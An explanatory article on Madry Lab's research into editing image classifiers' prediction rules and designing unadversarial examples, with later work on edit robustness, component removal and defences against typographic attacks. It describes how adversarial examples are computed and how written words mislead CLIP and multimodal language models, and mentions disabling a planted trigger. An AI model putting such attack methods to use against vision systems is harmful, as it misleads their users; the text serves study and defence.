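# Madry Lab's research on editing classifiers and on unadversarial examples

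## What problem were the two papers trying to solve?

Madry Lab is Aleksander Madry's machine learning research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2021 the group and its collaborators presented two papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, on making image classifiers more reliable after training. One paper presents a way to edit a rule inside the classifier, and the other presents a way to change the look of the objects it has to recognize, without changing the classifier itself. The group works within the MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning, which researches AI systems fit for real-world use. *Center for Deployable Machine Learning (CDML)*, a page from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, names Madry as the center's lead.

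### How a classifier comes to depend on the road

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "car", "dog" or "airliner". The class with the highest score is its prediction. The classifier computes these scores in a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before it, using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes the result on. The numbers passed between layers are the classifier's internal representations of the picture. In early layers they mostly track edges and colors, and in later layers they track larger things, such as wheels, fur or asphalt.

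Training sets the weights, starting from random values and using a large set of correctly labeled pictures. A formula called the loss measures how bad the predictions are. It is small when the correct class gets a high score and large when a wrong class does. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, changes each one slightly in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. In the lecture slides *Machine Learning*, Mądry writes this as finding the weights θ that minimize loss(θ, x, y), where x is a picture and y is its correct label.

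Suppose nearly every car in the training pictures is on a paved road. Weights that raise the "car" score when wheels are present lower the loss, and so do weights that raise it when asphalt is present. Nothing in the loss formula favors the wheels, so the trained classifier uses both. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) calls such a dependence of the output on a visual concept a prediction rule. One of its examples is a classifier that treats road as evidence for "race car". The asphalt rule works well when the asphalt is visible, but when snow covers the road, the "car" score drops and the classifier may choose another class even though the car is in plain view.

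Researchers call the change from dry roads to snowy ones a distribution shift, meaning any difference between a model's training data and the data it encounters in use. The road is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not in use. Such features are hard to keep out because models tend to learn the simplest features available as shortcuts to a lower loss, according to *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025).

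The usual repair is fine-tuning, which means training the classifier further with gradient descent on a smaller set of new examples (here, cars on snow). Fine-tuning can be local, changing the weights of one layer, or global, changing that layer and all the later ones.

Much of the research on these failures uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web labeled by paid online workers. According to *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), the version from a 2010 competition has roughly 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes and another 50,000 validation images for checking a trained model on pictures it has not seen. Since the validation and training pictures come from the same source, a classifier can score well on validation with the help of spurious features. ImageNet-C, a harder test, applies 15 kinds of artificial damage to the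 validation images, including noise, blur and weather effects, each at five severities (*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, 2018). Unlike an ordinary ImageNet classifier, OpenAI's model CLIP has no fixed list of classes. It compares a picture with written descriptions and picks the best match, so a user can add a class by describing it.

### Adversarial examples

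Snow falls by accident, but a person can also search for the change to a picture that does the most damage. The result is an adversarial example: an input that someone has altered by optimization so that a model gets it wrong. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, give the standard definition:

δ_adv = arg max over δ ∈ Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

Here f_θ is the classifier with weights θ, x is the original picture, y is the correct label and L is the loss. The symbol δ is a change to the pixels, and Δ is the set of permitted changes, for instance only those too small for a person to notice. The formula gives the permitted change that maximizes the loss.

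The search uses the same method as training, but it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss. If a step takes the picture outside the permitted set, the attack moves it back before the next step. A few steps are often enough. In an example from Mądry's slides, a classifier labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. Adding a computed pattern, scaled down to 0.005 of its strength, makes the classifier label the photograph "airliner" with 99% confidence, though a person still sees the same pig in both pictures.

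### Two earlier findings

For years many researchers treated this sensitivity as a defect, a quirk of high-dimensional data or of too few training examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the tiny patterns carry real information about the label. Their definitions make the idea precise. A feature f is any function that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) over the data is positive, so that its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an adversary has applied to each picture the permitted change that hurts the feature most:

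average over (x, y) of [ min over δ ∈ Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful non-robust feature helps a classifier label ordinary pictures, but an attacker can flip it.

To find out whether classifiers can learn from such features, the researchers built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They took images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and assigned each class a wrong target by a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, got the target "cat". They made a small adversarial change to each dog image until a standard classifier labeled it "cat", then used "cat" as its training label. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled ones. It got 43.7% right, where guessing would give 10%. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, the figure was 64.4%. When the researchers chose the wrong targets at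 random, the scores rose to 63.3% and 87.9%, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% after normal training.

The lower pair of numbers, from the set with fixed targets, is the stronger evidence. In that set every visible feature points to the wrong class, so a classifier that had learned only from what people can see would call the test dogs cats. Random targets give weaker evidence because the added change can contain a little robust signal. Gabriel Goh raised this objection, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted it in *Discussion and Author Responses* but pointed out that the fixed-target set controls for it. They also narrowed the claim, agreeing that some adversarial examples come from "bugs" such as overfitting but arguing that fixing those bugs would still leave the ones that come from useful features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust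 features are entangled with robust ones and may be easier to interpret than they look.

The group also found that classifiers rely on an image's background, a cue that anyone can see. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as "vehicle", then cut out the objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In one test set, the background came from another picture of the same class. In a second, it came from a picture of a random class. Both sets contain the rough edges of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background. A ResNet-50, a widely used classifier design, with ordinary ImageNet training scored 82.3% on the first set and 76.3% on the second. The same design trained on the nine broad classes fell from 89.9% to 75.6%.

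Classifiers can often identify an object's class from the background alone. Those trained only on pictures with the objects removed still got around 40 to 50% of normal pictures right, compared with 11% for guessing. In about 35% of the test pictures, a standard classifier was right about the original but wrong about the same object on a random background. The researchers also searched for backgrounds that would mislead the classifier, and for 87.5% of the objects they found at least one that made it name the background's class. That figure describes the worst case, so the averages above are a better guide to ordinary use.

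In the same experiments, the more accurate classifiers lost less accuracy when the background changed. Six years later, classifiers still depend on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models on objects pasted onto progressively less suitable backgrounds. Accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points between the best-matched and worst-matched pairs. Every model, including CLIP, showed the decline, though a minority of individual backgrounds had the opposite effect.

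### Why more data is an awkward remedy

The natural way to fix the car classifier is to photograph cars on snow, label the photographs and fine-tune on them. Santurkar and colleagues object that this takes a lot of work, since someone has to find or take pictures of every affected class in the new conditions, and a classifier that relies on roads to recognize cars probably does so for trucks, buses and motorcycles too. They also object that the fix is indirect. A label gives the right answer but not the reason for it, so a classifier can fit the new pictures by picking up some other accidental cue.

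The background experiments support the second point. Xiao and colleagues varied the amount of training data sixteenfold. More data generally raised accuracy, but the gap in accuracy between matching and random backgrounds barely changed. Training on pictures with randomized backgrounds did shrink the gap. It raised accuracy on the random-background test by 17.3 points but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures. To use this remedy, however, a developer must already know that backgrounds are the problem and be able to separate them from the objects.

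Salman and colleagues describe a similar limit in training for robustness. When engineers know which shift to expect, training on examples of it often helps. But in earlier work they cite, making CIFAR classifiers robust to JPEG compression significantly lowered their accuracy on clean images. A drone may also encounter smoke, snow or an odd camera angle that nobody thought to include in the training data. Extra data and robust training improve performance on unfamiliar inputs, but it still falls short of performance on familiar ones.

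### Changing the rule or changing the object

The editing paper changes the classifier directly. If the classifier treats asphalt as evidence for a car, and snow now covers the asphalt, one can edit the classifier to handle snow the way it already handles asphalt. The method makes a small, calculated change to the weights of a single layer (a rank-one edit) and needs almost no new data. Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras, Mahalaxmi Elango, David Bau, Antonio Torralba and Madry, all at MIT, posted the paper on 2 December 2021 and presented it at NeurIPS that year.

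The unadversarial paper is about a year older. It addresses cases where the people who run a vision system also control the objects it has to recognize. A drone company, for example, can choose the surface of its landing pads as well as the software that finds them. Painting the pad bright yellow would be a guess based on human eyesight, and the 2019 experiments had shown that classifiers also use patterns that people do not perceive. Salman and colleagues therefore reverse the adversarial search. They look for the pattern that makes the model's loss as small as possible and put it on the object as a printed patch or a surface texture.

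The work was a collaboration between Hadi Salman (the first author), Sai Vemprala and Ashish Kapoor at Microsoft Research and Andrew Ilyas, Logan Engstrom and Madry at MIT. Microsoft Research described the project in a blog post, *Unadversarial examples*, on 22 December 2020, and Salman and colleagues presented the paper at NeurIPS 2021. The approach requires less knowledge of what will go wrong than fine-tuning does, since nobody has to predict the weather over the landing pad. It does require permission to alter the object, which a drone company has for its own pads but a carmaker lacks for other people's cars.

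## How does rewriting a prediction rule work, and what did it fix?

The editing method comes from work on image generators, which produce new pictures instead of labeling existing ones. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) took a generator trained on photographs of churches and changed one layer so that trees appeared where domes would have been. The change affected every picture the generator produced afterward, not just the example used to specify it. Two of the researchers, David Bau and Antonio Torralba, then worked with Madry's group on a version for classifiers.

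### A layer as a memory

A layer mainly multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. At each location in the picture, the layer receives a list of numbers, k, and returns another list, v = Wk. Bau and colleagues call k a key and v a value, and treat the layer as a memory that returns a value for each key. They found that the same key tends to appear at similar places in different pictures, so a key can stand for a concept such as "dome". To replace domes with trees, one changes W so that the key for "dome" returns the value for "tree". The later layers, whose weights are unchanged, then produce a tree.

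The difficulty is that W also handles every other concept. If all keys were at right angles to one another, one could add a new pair to the matrix without affecting the rest. Real keys overlap, so changing the value for one key shifts the values for others. Bau and colleagues therefore look for the matrix W′ that returns the new value v* for the key k* and adds as little squared error as possible for the other keys. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint, and its solution has the form

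W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The matrix C describes the layer's usual keys and is the sum of each key times its own transpose, kkᵀ. Directions that are common among the keys get large entries in C, so multiplying by the inverse, C⁻¹, shrinks them relative to rare directions. Λ is a column of numbers, one for each output of the layer, chosen so that W′k* equals v*. The ᵀ turns the column C⁻¹k* into a row. A column times a row gives a "rank-one" matrix, meaning that its rows are all multiples of one another.

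To see what C does, suppose each key has only two numbers and the layer returns every key unchanged, so W is the identity matrix. If the layer's usual keys are four copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1), then C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edit should make the layer return (1, 0) for the key (1, 1).

1. Multiplying the key by C⁻¹ gives (0.25, 1).
2. The required change in the output is (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1). Dividing it by the dot product of (0.25, 1) and (1, 1), which is 1.25, gives Λ = (0, −0.8).
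3. The column Λ times the row (0.25, 1) is [[0, 0], [−0.2, −0.8]]. Adding this to the identity gives W′ = [[1, 0], [−0.2, 0.2]].

The new matrix turns (1, 1) into (1, 0), as required. It turns the common key (1, 0) into (1, −0.2), a shift of 0.2, and the rare key (0, 1) into (0, 0.2), a shift of 0.8. Most of the unwanted change therefore affects the rare key. Without C, both keys would shift by 0.5, and the total squared change over the five usual keys would be 1.25 instead of 0.80.

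Only the kinds of keys that went into C get this protection. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* that a key from an unfamiliar environment may lie partly outside the space that the usual keys span. The edit then cannot fully separate the new key from the usual ones, and it disturbs the usual ones more.

Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so Bau and colleagues could not calculate Λ directly as in the example. They kept the direction C⁻¹k* fixed and searched for Λ by gradient descent. In one layer they describe, a key has 512 numbers and a value has 2,304, so the search adjusts 2,304 numbers instead of nearly 1.2 million weights. The direct calculation works for layers that are simple matrix multiplications, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) uses it to change facts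 in a language model.

For generators, restricting the edit to one direction greatly reduced changes to the rest of the picture. In 10,000 generated church pictures, the rank-one edit changed 48.65% of dome pixels to trees, while fine-tuning all the weights changed 10.16%. Training the same single layer without the restriction changed 41.32%, but it scored 0.45 on a measure of visible difference outside the domes, compared with 0.03 for the rank-one edit.

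### The version for classifiers

Editing a classifier requires a key for the concept that causes errors and a value for the concept that should replace it. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* gets both from an exemplar, a pair of pictures that differ in one concept. The procedure for cars on snow is as follows.

1. Take a photograph x of a vehicle on a road and mark the pixels that show the road.
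2. Make a copy x′ and paste a snow texture over those pixels.
3. Choose a layer L. Run x′ through the layers before L and record the keys at the snowy locations.
4. Run the original x through L as well and record the values at the same locations, which represent road.
5. Change the weights of L so that the snow keys return the road values.

The last step solves this problem:

minimize over Λ the sum, over (i, j) in S, of ‖v*ᵢⱼ − f(k*ᵢⱼ; W′)‖, where W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

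S is the set of marked locations, scaled down to the layer's coarser grid, and (i, j) is one of them. The function f is everything the layer computes, including its nonlinear steps, and the double bars denote the distance between the value the layer returns and the value it should return. A patch of snow produces many slightly different keys, so k* is replaced by a single direction d, the top eigenvector of the keys, which is the direction that best summarizes them. With only one key, d points along that key and the formula is the same as in the worked example.

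The calculation does not use the picture's label, so the edit should help with any vehicle on snow. When there are several exemplars, S includes the locations from all of them.

### Vehicles on snow

For the first test, Santurkar and colleagues edited a VGG16 classifier, an older and widely used design, that had been trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. Their only exemplar was an ImageNet photograph of a police van with snow texture pasted over the road. They then collected real photographs of seven other ImageNet classes in snowy scenes from the photo-sharing site Flickr: racing car, army tank, fire truck, car wheel, traffic light, school bus and motor scooter. Each class had about 20 photographs except one, which had nine.

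The edit improved accuracy on several of these classes, none of which was the class in the exemplar. Snow had strongly influenced some of the original predictions. The unedited classifier labeled one traffic light "snowplow" and one motor scooter "snowmobile", and the edited one got both right. According to *Editing a Classifier*, the group's blog post about the work, neither local nor global fine-tuning on the same exemplar corrected any of the predictions.

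An edit that makes a classifier treat snow like road could do harm where snow is useful evidence, as it is for skis. To check, the researchers used a segmentation model, which outlines the objects and materials in a picture, to find the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow. Accuracy on them fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a loss of three images. This suggests the edit does little harm on snowy pictures in general, but an average over many classes could hide a larger loss in a class that depends on snow. Santurkar and colleagues caution that the edit may be inappropriate if a class cannot be recognized without snow, and their blog post lists confining an edit to a particular context as an open problem.

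The improvement was measured on roughly 130 photographs. In a class with 20 photographs, each one accounts for five percentage points, and in the class with nine, each accounts for 11. The consistent direction of the results across classes is therefore better evidence than the size of the gain in any one class. Other researchers still use the set. Kim and Do (2025) used it in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* to test a different editing method on newer models, and they also repeated the second test.

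### The word "iPod"

The second test used a typographic attack, in which a written word makes a model misclassify an object. Gabriel Goh and colleagues had found that a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it made CLIP classify various household objects as iPods. Santurkar and colleagues reproduced the attack on six objects with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP. They then edited the model so that the word "iPod" would have the same effect as a blank label.

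They tried two exemplars, a real photograph of a teapot with the handwritten word attached and an ImageNet picture of a can opener with the word pasted on in type. They made the other image in each pair by covering the word with a white patch. Both edits corrected all the errors. The can-opener result is more convincing because the test objects also included a teapot, whereas the can-opener edit had to generalize from typed to handwritten text and from one object to others.

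Global fine-tuning also corrected many of the errors, but only with certain settings, and it made the model worse in other ways. The fine-tuned model sometimes associated the word "iPod" with whatever class the training picture belonged to, which replaced one false association with another. It also sometimes became less accurate on pictures of real iPods. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may have worked partly by changing how readily the model predicts certain classes, which would explain these side effects.

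The 2021 experiment was very small, with only six photographs and one word. *SCAM* (2025), a collection of typographic attacks, has 1,162 photographs with 206 different attack words. Models are still vulnerable to these attacks. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of such attacks on household robots, cites an average accuracy drop of 26% across the 99 models tested on SCAM. The 2021 experiment shows that an edit can remove the effect of a word the developer already knows about. It did not test whether the edit helps with any other word, and the group names editing several rules at once as another open problem in its blog post.

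### Testing many edits at once

Collecting real photographs for every possible edit would take too long, so Santurkar and colleagues built a pipeline that produces test cases automatically. A segmentation model first finds a concept, such as "wheel", in existing pictures. Style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, then changes only that region, for instance to make the wheels look wooden. The researchers chose the textures by hand to keep the changes realistic. They tested VGG and ResNet classifiers trained on ImageNet and on Places-365, a collection of scene photographs.

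Each test case pairs one concept with one style. The exemplars all come from a single class, picked at random, such as "car". The other altered pictures, from that class and from others, serve for tuning (30%) and final testing (70%). In half of the variants the test pictures have the same wood texture as the exemplars, and in the other half they have different wood textures. The researchers counted only pictures that the classifier had labeled correctly before the alteration, because an edit to the wheels should not have to repair unrelated mistakes. Their measure is

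% errors corrected = (N_pre − N_post) / N_pre

where N_pre and N_post are the numbers of altered pictures that the classifier gets wrong before and after the edit. If wooden wheels cause 50 mistakes and the edited classifier makes 30, the score is (50 − 30)/50, or 40%. If it makes 60, the score is −20%. To rule out edits that fix wheels by damaging everything else, the researchers accepted only settings that lowered ordinary test accuracy by at most 0.25%. They report that the exact limit made little difference to the results.

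Editing and fine-tuning both corrected a fair share of the errors on new pictures from the exemplars' own class, even with different textures. On other classes, editing with only three exemplars often reduced errors by more than 20 percentage points, while fine-tuning usually caused more errors than it fixed. Using more exemplars or a looser accuracy limit often made fine-tuning worse on those classes. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper that an edit changes how a classifier treats a concept and not just one class, since it covers many concepts, two datasets and several classifiers.

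The gains may be higher than a developer could expect in practice, however. The researchers picked the layer and other settings that worked best on tuning pictures that included altered examples from other classes, which a developer with three pictures of wooden-wheeled cars would not have. Fine-tuning had the same advantage, so the comparison between the methods stands. The snow and iPod tests partly address the concern about inflated gains, because for those the researchers took the settings from the synthetic study instead of tuning on the real photographs.

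The researchers also removed combinations of concept and class where the edit would make no sense, such as altering the dog in pictures of poodles. The averages therefore cover only edits that a person had already judged reasonable.

The comparison with fine-tuning raises a more serious question because the two methods received different information. Fine-tuning used the altered picture and its label, while editing used the altered picture and the original, without a label. A few pictures all labeled "car" can easily teach a classifier to predict "car" whenever a picture contains wooden wheels, which would improve its accuracy on cars but reduce it on every other vehicle. The pair of pictures shows which concept changed and how the classifier should treat the change. Some of editing's advantage on other classes may therefore come from the pair rather than the rank-one formula.

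### Which parts of the method matter

Santurkar and colleagues helped to separate these explanations with one of their ablations, experiments that remove or vary one part of a method. They kept the image pairs and still edited a single layer, but dropped the rank-one restriction. This version corrected considerably fewer errors, both in the exemplars' class and in others, so the image pairs alone do not account for the results. A layer has enough weights to fit a few exemplars in ways that do not carry over to new pictures, and restricting the change to one direction limits this overfitting.

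Edits to later layers, which detect larger things, generally worked better, but Yang and colleagues show that this does not always hold. When they corrected faults in a ResNet-18 one layer at a time, the results varied widely between layers, and their analysis does not guarantee that any fixed choice is best.

The third ablation showed, less expectedly, that editing classifiers worked better when the method ignored the mask and used the whole picture. Bau and colleagues had applied the new key-value pairs only at the marked locations. Santurkar and colleagues suspect that including the rest of the picture limits how much the edit changes the layer. The two pictures are the same outside the altered region, so including that area pushes the layer to keep returning its old values there. The snow and iPod edits also used the whole picture.

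### Finding rules to edit

To edit a rule, the developer has to know which one is at fault, and the pipeline behind the synthetic tests can also help find it. If altering a concept lowers a classifier's accuracy on some class, the classifier probably relies on that concept to recognize the class. When the researchers altered the grass in ImageNet pictures, VGG16's accuracy on "croquet ball" fell by 25%, while its accuracy on "collie" stayed the same. The class "groom" depended on the presence of a dress, and "tench", a kind of fish, on the presence of a person.

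The choice of style affects the result. Giving plants a floral texture lowered accuracy on "damselfly" by 15% more than making them snowy did. A drop in accuracy can therefore come from a confusing new texture as well as from the loss of the original concept, so a developer should try several styles before concluding that a classifier depends on plants.

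## Do the edits hold up in later tests, and are there better ways to make them?

Santurkar and colleagues checked that their edits did little harm to accuracy on ordinary pictures. But classifiers are also used on blurred, noisy and badly lit pictures, and an edit could reduce accuracy on those even if it doesn't on ordinary ones. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for this problem in *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks*.

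### Accuracy on damaged pictures

The researchers, most of them at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reused the vehicles-on-snow test and built 136 synthetic editing tasks by combining 17 concepts with eight styles. For the synthetic tasks, they edited VGG16 and a vision transformer, a newer design that splits a picture into patches and uses units called attention heads to combine information across them. They then applied 19 kinds of image damage at five severities, using the code behind ImageNet-C.

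They measured how much accuracy an edited model loses on damaged pictures, such as blurred photographs. The original-task penalty is the loss on damaged versions of ordinary pictures, such as photographs from all the ImageNet classes. The editing-task penalty is the loss on damaged versions of the pictures that the edit should fix, such as photographs of vehicles on snow.

Every editing method tested made the models less robust, but how much depended on the method and the layer. On ordinary pictures, rewriting reduced VGG16's robustness less than fine-tuning a single layer did, at every severity. On the edited task, rewriting also reduced robustness less than two kinds of fine-tuning that changed many layers. Methods that changed fewer weights generally preserved more robustness, but fine-tuning certain single layers of CLIP did more harm than fine-tuning the whole model.

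Two flaws in the experiment affect the detailed results, but neither is likely to explain the general decline. The exemplars came from the same ImageNet validation pictures that were damaged to make the test set. This overlap, at most 1.04% of the set, would tend to make edited models look better. The team's version of rewriting also subtracted the average key before computing the matrix C, which the original method does not do, but this change affects only one of the methods.

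### How much comes from the small update

Brown and colleagues also asked whether the rank-one formula, with its carefully chosen direction, is necessary. Their first new method, direct low-rank editing, changes a layer's weights from W to W + UVᵀ, where U and V are narrow matrices. With a rank of one, U is a single column and Vᵀ a single row. Direct editing finds both by gradient descent instead of calculating the row from C. It aims to make the layer's output for the altered picture as close as possible to its output for the original.

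The simpler method was competitive with rewriting, and the researchers concluded that much of rewriting's effectiveness comes from the low rank alone. This agrees with the 2021 ablation, in which edits were much less effective without the rank-one restriction. But direct editing did poorly on damaged pictures from the edited task, so the calculated direction may still make the fix more durable.

Their second method, one-layer interpolation, fine-tunes a single layer and then blends the old and new weights:

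W_blend = (1 − α)W + αW′

Setting α to 0 gives the original model, 1 gives the fully edited one, and 0.5 gives the average of the two. As α rises, accuracy on the edited task generally rises and accuracy on ImageNet falls. When the researchers plotted the two accuracies against each other, the curve bowed outward, so a partial blend can keep much of the improvement while losing less ImageNet accuracy. Earlier work had found this for models fine-tuned in every layer, and Brown and colleagues found that it also holds for single-layer and low-rank changes.

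The researchers tried interpolation on CLIP with three new tasks, two using digits (MNIST and SVHN) and one using driving scenes (KITTI). On the digits, fine-tuning the whole model gave the better trade-off between task accuracy and ImageNet accuracy. On the driving scenes, fine-tuning one of the later layers gave higher task accuracy for the same ImageNet accuracy. Fine-tuning some single layers on the driving scenes also kept more accuracy on ImageNet-C than fine-tuning the whole model, at every blend they measured.

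These results make the original comparison with fine-tuning look less decisive. Santurkar and colleagues compared rewriting with label-based fine-tuning that had no rank restriction or blending. Blended fine-tuning and a low-rank update trained on the same image pairs are both stronger competitors. But Brown and colleagues drew their synthetic exemplars from all the classes in the test, while the original exemplars came from a single class. They note that nobody had tested whether their methods carry over to classes absent from the edit, where rewriting had its clearest advantage.

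### Removing parts of a model

Madry's group next developed a different editing method, which treats a classifier as a collection of small components and searches for the ones that cause an error (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024, *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*). In a ResNet-50, the components are 22,720 filters, each of which detects a pattern. In a vision transformer, they are rows of the weight matrices.

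Their method for measuring each component's influence, COAR, works as follows.

1. Switch off a random 5 or 10% of the components by setting their weights to zero.
2. Run a picture through the weakened model and record the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A positive margin means a correct prediction.
3. Repeat with other random subsets, between 50,000 and 200,000 times depending on the model.
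4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the margin from the components left on: margin ≈ b + the sum of wᵢ over those components.

If a filter's wᵢ is −0.3, the formula predicts that switching it off will raise the margin by 0.3. The formula simply adds up the components' separate effects, so interactions between them could make it inaccurate. For an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 5% of its components off, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was 0.65. The correlation was 0.34 when each component's influence was estimated by switching off that component alone.

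The editing method, COAR-Edit, needs target pictures, whose predictions should change, and reference pictures, whose predictions should not. For each component it calculates

τ = (μ_T − μ_R) / √(σ_T²/n_T + σ_R²/n_R)

where μ is the average of the component's w over the target pictures (T) or the reference pictures (R), σ² is its variance and n is the number of pictures. A strongly negative τ marks a component whose removal should help the targets much more than it affects the references. The method switches off the components with the most negative scores. To make a model worse at something, it switches off those with the most positive scores.

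Shah and colleagues tried this on five tasks:

| Task | Components removed | Accuracy before and after | Cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one misclassified ImageNet picture | 3 in the example shown | wrong, then right | median loss of at most 0.2% over separate edits for every misclassified validation picture |
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 | 66% to 20% | overall accuracy preserved |
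| Improve the worst subgroup in Waterbirds | 210 | 64% to 83% | average accuracy preserved |
| Improve the worst subgroup in CelebA | 26 | 47% to 85% | 5% drop in test accuracy |
| Disable a planted trigger (a blue square) | 25 | 37% to 84% | at most 1% on pictures without the trigger |
| Resist words pasted on digitally | 300 | 51% to 89% | accuracy on pictures without words preserved |
| Resist real written words | the same 300 | 54% to 86% | same edit as above |

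Waterbirds, a set of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, directly tests the background problem. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs. For both sets, 20 training pictures from each subgroup were enough to find the edit.

The typographic test is most similar to the "iPod" experiment, but larger. It used 180 photographs of household objects and a CLIP vision transformer. Words such as "taxi", "twitter" and "EU" in the photographs reduced the model's accuracy from 95% to just over 50%. Shah and colleagues chose which components to edit using only 15 pairs of pictures, with and without digitally added words, and measured the improvement on other pictures. The edit also worked on real written words, which is good evidence that it did more than remove sensitivity to one typeface.

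Removing components suits this problem because the model only needs to ignore the misleading word. It suits snow-covered roads less well. Switching off components might stop the model from treating snow as evidence for "snowmobile", but it could not replace the evidence for "car" that the road provided before snow hid it. Rewriting can replace that evidence because it assigns the value for road to the key for snow. COAR-Edit also needs many thousands of runs of the model, though the group found that between a fifth and half as many runs still gave good estimates. Shah and colleagues describe removal as a coarse tool and probably not the most effective way to edit a model. They chose it to test whether their measurements could guide edits at all.

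### Typographic attacks since 2021

Later measurements show how vulnerable the model in the "iPod" experiment was to misleading text. *SCAM* tested models on photographs of objects beside handwritten notes, and on copies with the writing covered. The models had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. OpenAI's ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the design that Santurkar and colleagues edited, got 97.8% right with the writing covered and 36.6% with it visible, which is worse than guessing. Its drop was more than twice the average for the CLIP-type models tested. Larger models were no less vulnerable than smaller ones, but training data made a large difference.

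The danger extends to multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. They usually turn the picture into numbers with a vision encoder like CLIP's. A 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, an open model, fell from 98.9% to 58.0%. The strongest commercial models in the test lost much less: Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) fell from 99.3% to 91.1%, and GPT-4o (2024) from 99.5% to 96.8%. Because of the models' age, these figures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

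One effective repair for CLIP is to switch off the attention heads that pass on written words. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) rank the heads by how much of their attention falls on text in a picture. They go down the ranking and switch off each head whose removal improves accuracy on pictures attacked with added words, stopping before ordinary accuracy falls by a full percentage point. The method removed at most about a tenth of the heads. On a version of ImageNet with 100 classes and added words, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points in five sizes of CLIP, while accuracy on the clean pictures fell by less than one point.

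The method also helped on real photographs, but it did not fully fix the problem. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs with written words, accuracy rose by 12 to 17 points, to between 62% and 73%. On the 180 photographs that Shah and colleagues had used, the smallest model improved from 54% to 85%, almost the same gain as COAR-Edit's. *Dyslexify* had a harder task there because it chose its heads using other pictures. A larger model gained only 10 points on that set, while Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that adds a trained token to CLIP's text input, gained 32. Defense-Prefix did less well than *Dyslexify* on the other two sets of real attacks.

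The repair also helped a skin-cancer classifier based on CLIP. Added text lowered the classifier's accuracy by up to 22%, and switching off heads raised its accuracy under attack by up to 19.3%. However, the repair makes a model worse at recognizing text, so it is unsuitable for tasks where the text in a picture matters. Hufe and colleagues also caution that it protects only the summary of the picture that CLIP uses for classification. Many multimodal models also use the separate patches, which can still contain information about the added word.

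Two papers address those models. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) adjusts attention inside the vision encoders of several multimodal models and reports substantial gains in answering questions about attacked pictures. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) is for commercial models whose weights are not public, so it edits the picture instead. It finds text likely to affect the answer, replaces it with two different irrelevant texts in turn, and checks whether the answers agree. Across four models, it had a recovery rate of 68 to 75% and a harm rate of about 1% or less. Developers can therefore considerably reduce the problem of typographic attacks, but they have not eliminated it.

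### From convolutional networks to transformers

Most of the 2021 experiments used convolutional networks such as VGG16, while much of the later work is on vision transformers. Some of it focuses on where to edit the model. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024) trains a second network to pick the weights to edit. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces spurious features through the model and switches them off with little loss of overall accuracy. One such feature is graffiti, which helps the model recognize a "freight car".

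*X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a method for medical images, by contrast, concentrates on protecting existing behavior. It restricts the change to a null space, where it cannot affect the layer's usual keys. If those keys all had the form (a, 0), for example, an edit could act only on the second number. The original method penalizes changes to common keys, whereas *X-Edit* rules them out. This guarantee covers only the representations used in the calculation.

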